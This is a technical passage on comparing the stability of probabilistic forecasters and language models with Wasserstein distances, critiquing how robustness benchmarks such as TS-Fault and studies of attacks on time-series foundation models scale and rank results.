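The floor is much higher for joint distributions. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between a sample of n draws and the distribution it comes from. As *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the theorem, if the tails are light enough, the bound on W1 shrinks like 1/√n for a single value, like log(n)/√n for two values, and like n^(−1/d) for d values when d is 3 or more. For a path of 24 hourly values, halving the bound takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as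 many draws.

Suppose the 24 values are independent and standard normal. Two random paths are then about 6.9 apart in Euclidean distance, and even the closest of 100 new paths is typically almost 5 from a given path. Every path in one set must be moved at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other, so the floor is almost 5 or more. A real shift of one standard deviation in every hour would move the joint distribution by √24, or 4.9. The example is extreme because real hourly values depend on each other. If the paths differ mainly in overall level, the floor is closer to that of a single value.

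Sliced distances reduce the problem to one dimension by projecting every path onto a random direction, computing W1 between the projected values and averaging over many directions. In the example, each projection is standard normal, so the floor with 100 draws falls to about 0.18. The shift also shrinks, from 4.9 to 0.81, but it is now more than four times the floor.

However, a small sliced distance no longer limits the change in the expected value of every path statistic with slope at most 1. In the earlier example, where two days' sales move together in one distribution and in opposite directions in the other, the sliced distance is 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the joint distributions and 0 for each day alone. A user who knows which quantity matters, such as the two-day total, can do better by computing W1 for that quantity directly.

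### Choosing a scale

Suppose model A forecasts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 crates, and a perturbation shifts it by 3 crates. Model B forecasts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 crates, and the same perturbation shifts it by 6 crates.

| Model | W1 | W1 divided by spread | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Sampling floor, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.36 |
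| B | 6 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 3.6 |

Model A's predictions are more stable when measured in crates, while model B's are more stable relative to its own uncertainty. Which ranking is more useful depends on the user's purpose, as did the earlier choice between W1 and the Rényi divergence.

Dividing by the spread makes vague forecasts look more stable. If model A's standard deviation tripled to 6 with no other change, its relative movement would fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

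Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the scale of the series doesn't change how models rank on any single series, but it can reverse their ranking over several. Suppose one product sells 1,000 crates a week and another sells 10. A perturbation moves model A's forecasts by 10 and 5 crates, and model B's by 20 and 1. Model A moves less in total, by 15 crates against 21. Relative to sales, however, model A moves by 1 and 50 per cent and model B by 2 and 10 per cent, so model A moves more on average. The average size of a series is a poor measure of scale when zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. The standard deviation avoids that problem.

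Many studies report a model's loss of accuracy relative to its error on clean inputs, which favours inaccurate models. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 21 forecasters on six datasets with artificial faults in the input, such as displaced spikes, failing sensors, and changes of trend that coincide with missing data. They measured the squared error of point forecasts. The faults raised the average error of two networks, N-BEATS and FEDformer, by similar amounts, 21.1 and 23.2. Yet the ratio of faulted to clean error was 54.6 for N-BEATS and only 22.6 for FEDformer. The ratios differ because N-BEATS had the lowest clean error of the 21 forecasters, 0.45, while FEDformer's was 1.07. Zhao and colleagues use this pair to warn that the ratio depends on clean error.

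The paper's main finding is that models with higher accuracy on clean data tend to be less robust. It ranks robustness by the median percentage rise in error, and its table gives a rank correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and robustness. If the models are ranked instead by the average absolute rise in error, the correlation calculated from the same table is 0.04. The forecaster that repeats the latest value comes last in clean accuracy and fourth in robustness by the published ranking, but 18th by absolute rise. Part of the difference comes from using a mean instead of a median, because a few extreme faults dominate the means. Even so, the claimed trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends heavily on the measure.

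### Forecasters that ignore their input

A model that returns the same distribution for every input has a W1 of 0 under every perturbation, so it ranks first if models are compared on stability alone. Mixing any model's forecast half and half with a fixed distribution halves W1, because it halves the gap between the cumulative curves at every point. Reporting accuracy on clean inputs alongside W1 exposes both problems.

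The faults barely affected two recurrent networks in *TS-Fault*, an LSTM and a GRU, which had error ratios of 1.07 and 1.14. A possible reason is that the internal state of such networks has a fixed range, so an extreme input can't push the output arbitrarily far. Their errors on clean inputs were more than 50 per cent higher than that of N-BEATS, but with faults the LSTM's average error was 0.78, compared with 21.6 for N-BEATS. The LSTM therefore has the lower average error overall if more than about 1.3 per cent of inputs contain such faults.

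*TS-Fault* scores every forecast against the future of the original series, even when the fault adds a new trend to the input. A model that follows the new trend therefore scores worse, although its forecast would be right if the trend were real. As with the correct posteriors discussed earlier, the least sensitive model is not necessarily the best.

### Bounds of unequal quality

Suppose the best attack found on one model moves its forecast by 2 crates, and a certificate guarantees that the forecast can't move by more than 10. For a second model, the figures are 3 and 5. The first model looks more stable when we compare attacks, but the second does when we compare certificates, and either model could have the larger true worst case. We can be certain which is more stable only if one model's certified limit is lower than the movement an attack has achieved on the other.

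Different attacks can have very different effects on the same model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and trims each step to fit the budget, raised the mean absolute error of a forecaster of US births only from 379.1 to 379.5, while a second attack raised it to 922.4. Testing with PGD alone would have made this forecaster look robust. Certificates also vary in tightness. For example, the smoothing bound allowed a slope of 10 for a forecaster whose true slope was 0.

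Averages over inputs hide rare failures. A model whose prediction moves by 60 crates on 1 per cent of inputs and not at all on the others has an average movement of 0.6 crates, which looks better than a model whose prediction moves by 1 crate on every input. The ε–η definition of Yoon and colleagues applies to one input at a time, so it would distinguish the two models. Zhao and colleagues define both an average and a worst-case risk, but the worst-case risk takes the worst case over the settings of a fault and still averages over inputs.

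### Six pretrained forecasters

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* is the broadest comparison of pretrained forecasters under attack, covering six models and eight datasets. TimesFM, TimeMoE and UniTS return point forecasts, while Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS return distributions. Each model read 128 past values, and the attacker could change the latest 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of them. Each change was limited to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input. The published figures are averages over all 16 combinations of these two settings.

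PGD ran for 300 steps. It doesn't work on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which sort values into bins and so provide no usable gradient. The SimBA attack needs only the model's outputs. It adds or subtracts patterns in random order and keeps each change that helps the attack. A third attack, which estimates gradients from small trial changes, was the weakest.

The study measures damage by the relative error deviation:

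(error after the attack − error before) / error before,

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means that the error doubled. The table gives the average over the eight datasets, calculated from the separate figures, and the range across them. The error is the normalized mean absolute error, which has the same formula as ND.

| Model | PGD, average | PGD, range | SimBA, average | SimBA, range |
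|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 14.6 to 48.8 | 2.24 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | – | 0.43 | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 1.35 | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile model, and it would look unstable under this attack on any choice of scale. On the solar power data, its clean error was 0.36 of the average output, so a deviation of 48.8 times that error implies that the forecasts moved by roughly 17 times the average output.

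The order of the other models is less certain. TimeMoE had the lowest average under PGD, but SimBA did more damage to it on all eight datasets. PGD therefore missed much worse perturbations, even though it has full access to the model. The researchers suspect that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network, disrupts the gradient. Using the more damaging attack on each dataset, UniTS comes first with 0.47, ahead of TimeMoE with 0.77 and Moirai with 0.92. Chronos has a low score, but only against attacks that don't use gradients. Moirai's average more than doubled when the attacker could use them.

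According to the paper, robustness scores are not directly comparable between models with different baseline errors, because the attacker doesn't know the future and therefore pushes the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast. The paper introduces the relative measure to address this, but that measure overstates the damage when the clean error is very low, so the paper also plots absolute errors.

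This overstatement can reverse a ranking. On the US births data, SimBA raised the error of TimesFM by about 0.06, from a clean error of about 0.02, and that of TabPFN-TS by about 0.25, from about 0.10. TimesFM still had the higher deviation, 3.16 compared with 2.50, because its clean error was smaller.

Clean error also affects two of the study's other findings. Short-term forecasts mostly looked more vulnerable than long-term ones, which the researchers say may be because long-term forecasts are less accurate to begin with. Larger models tended to degrade more under PGD, but the larger version of TimesFM did better than the smaller one, which the researchers attribute to its weak clean accuracy.

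None of these figures is a W1 distance between forecasts. The study's pseudocode uses the clean forecast as the reference for the score, which would measure how far the forecast moved. But the tables can't come from that version, because the error before the attack would then always be zero. Their reference was presumably the actual outcome. For the three point forecasters, W1 is the distance the forecast moved, so the study could have reported it without extra work.

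Scaling the budget by the variance makes its size depend on the units of the data, because variance has squared units. If a series has a standard deviation of 5 crates, its variance is 25, and a setting of 0.25 allows changes of 6.25 crates. If the same series is measured in bottles, with twelve to a crate, its variance is 3,600, and the same setting allows changes of 900 bottles, or 75 crates. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead would allow 1.25 crates in both cases. Scaling by the variance avoids this problem only if every input has first been scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and even then the largest budget allows all 128 values to change by a full standard deviation. All six models faced the same limit on any given dataset, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between datasets and averages over them.

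The attacker's budget also grew when the researchers lengthened the input from 128 to 512 values. Half of the values were open to change, so the attacker could alter 256 values instead of 64, each by as much as before. The error under PGD rose more than sevenfold, which the researchers describe as a drawback of longer contexts, but the larger budget may also have contributed. Keeping the total size of the perturbation fixed would separate the two effects.

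*EIDOS* (2026) tests newer models by adding random noise in proportion to each series' standard deviation, so the noise levels don't depend on the series' units. It scores the whole predicted distribution with a normalized CRPS.

| Noise level | Eidos | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | 0.481 | 0.515 |
| 0.4 | 0.621 | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| 0.6 | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.724 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.797 |

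Eidos lost the least accuracy in both absolute and relative terms. Chronos-2 was still more accurate than Eidos up to a noise level of 0.6, and only slightly less accurate at 0.8. Random noise shows how a model typically reacts, which can be much less than its reaction to a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size.

### Distances between texts

A language model also returns a predictive distribution, but its outcomes are texts, so W1 requires a distance between texts. As with image labels, setting the distance between any two different texts to 1 turns W1 into total variation. This doesn't work well for long answers because hardly any two are identical, so two sets of samples would be at or near the maximum distance even if they answered the same prompt.

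Edit distance counts changed characters or words, so it puts "take the tablets" close to "don't take the tablets" and far from a paraphrase. The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists are often compared by the cosine of the angle between them. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording questions without changing their meaning, tests both approaches against another language model's judgement on 313 pairs of questions. The rank correlation with that judgement was 0.57 for the cosine and −0.37 for edit distance. Neither measure is close to good enough to replace the judgement, and both may perform differently on a model's answers than on questions.

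For any choice of distance, duality guarantees that a small W1 means similar averages only for properties of a text that change gradually with that distance. If an embedding places two opposite recommendations close together, W1 can be small even when the outputs recommend opposite things. Cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) violates the triangle inequality, which the simple form of duality requires. Scaling each embedding to length 1 and using Euclidean distance avoids this second problem.

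Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether altering a prompt changes the distribution of answers. They sample answers to the original and altered prompts and compute two sets of cosine similarities, one between pairs of original answers and the other between original answers and answers to the altered prompt. They measure the size of the effect as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is a bounded, symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then reshuffle the pooled answers to estimate how large the divergence would be by chance.

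In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues compared each model's answers to a healthcare question with its answers when an instruction to act in some role preceded the question. They expected medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and other roles, such as comedian or child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the 8 tests with medical roles was significant, while 5 of the 8 with other roles were. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests were significant with medical roles and 6 of 28 with other roles.

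They conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the evidence is suggestive at best. If the seven significant results with medical roles had fallen at random among all 36 tests, there would have been a 14 per cent chance that none involved the two larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, also behaved as expected, with no significant changes for medical roles and three for the other roles.

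The measured effects also include a sampling floor, the divergence that random sampling produces even when the underlying distributions are identical. GPT-4's divergence was 0.22 for the doctor and 0.15 for a robot from the future, and neither was significant. The floor also depends on how much a model's answers vary, so ranking models by these divergences would run into the same problem as with narrow and wide forecasts.

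Whether a model counts as unaffected by a medical role depends on the distance and the embedding model. Rauba and colleagues repeated the comparison with other measures. With a Wasserstein distance, they found significant changes for the comedian, the reviewer and the child, but for no medical role. With the energy distance, which subtracts the average distances within each set from twice the average distance between the sets, they found significant changes for all eight roles. They found the same when they used the original method with any of three other embedding models. They stress that the relative patterns stay much the same, with the child and the comedian usually ranking highest.

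*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the energy distance to find the words in a prompt that matter most. It replaces a word with a synonym and compares 40 answers to the original prompt with 40 answers to the changed one. When the published code averages the distances within each set, it includes each answer's distance to itself, which is zero. As a result, even a synonym that has no effect gets a value of about 5 per cent of the average distance between two answers, and this value is higher for models with more varied answers. Leaving out the zeros would remove this bias.

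With enough samples, almost any rewording has a statistically significant effect. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model two versions of a question about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, and collected 168,700 answers to each. The model answered "Yes" 87.0 per cent of the time to one version and 94.8 per cent to the other. With a distance of 1 between "Yes" and "No", W1 between the two answer distributions is 0.078. Acharyya et al. attribute the change to the two dots in "R.A.", but their figure caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the wording may have differed too.

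Their remedy is to collect several phrasings that the user regards as equivalent, and to count a change only if the new answers differ enough from the answers to every phrasing. This is sensible for deciding whether a change matters more than rewording, but it would be a poor way to rank models, because a less robust model gets a wider tolerance. For example, a model whose share of "Yes" answers varies from 50 to 95 per cent across equivalent phrasings would be allowed larger changes than one whose share varies from 86 to 88 per cent.

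Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, represent an answer as a collection of points rather than a single embedding. Each point corresponds to a token (a word or part of a word) and comes from a middle layer of the model. They measure the distance between two answers as the 2-Wasserstein distance between their collections, and use the average distance between answers to one prompt as a warning sign of false statements. The same distance could serve as the cost of moving probability between texts when computing W1. Distances inside different models have different scales, so comparing models would require a common scale. When a model's internals are hidden, Ding and colleagues feed its answers through a second, accessible model. Feeding every model's answers through the same accessible model would provide a common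 scale.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would use the same inputs for all models and a perturbation budget in interpretable units, such as crates or standard deviations of the series. For each model and horizon, it would report the W1 between the forecasts before and after the perturbation. It would also report the W1 between two independent sets of draws for the unperturbed input, along with the number of draws. No single scale suits all users, so the table should also include the forecast's spread and its CRPS on clean inputs, from which readers can compute the ratio they need. Including a forecaster that ignores its input and one that repeats the latest value would show how stable a forecaster can be without any skill.

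Researchers should test each model with every attack that can run on it. They can also try each perturbation found for one model on all the others, which takes only one more forecast per model and input. This would let them test Chronos and TabPFN-TS with perturbations that PGD found on TimesFM or Moirai. The largest movement found on a model is a valid lower bound for that model wherever the perturbation came from, provided that the researchers measure it again with fresh draws.

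The results should include the distribution of W1 over inputs, or at least the average, a high percentile and the maximum. A test on 1,000 inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that affects 1 input in 10,000. Where certified upper bounds on W1 exist, they should appear in the same table as the largest W1 found by attacks. Two models should not be ranked if their ranges between these two values overlap.
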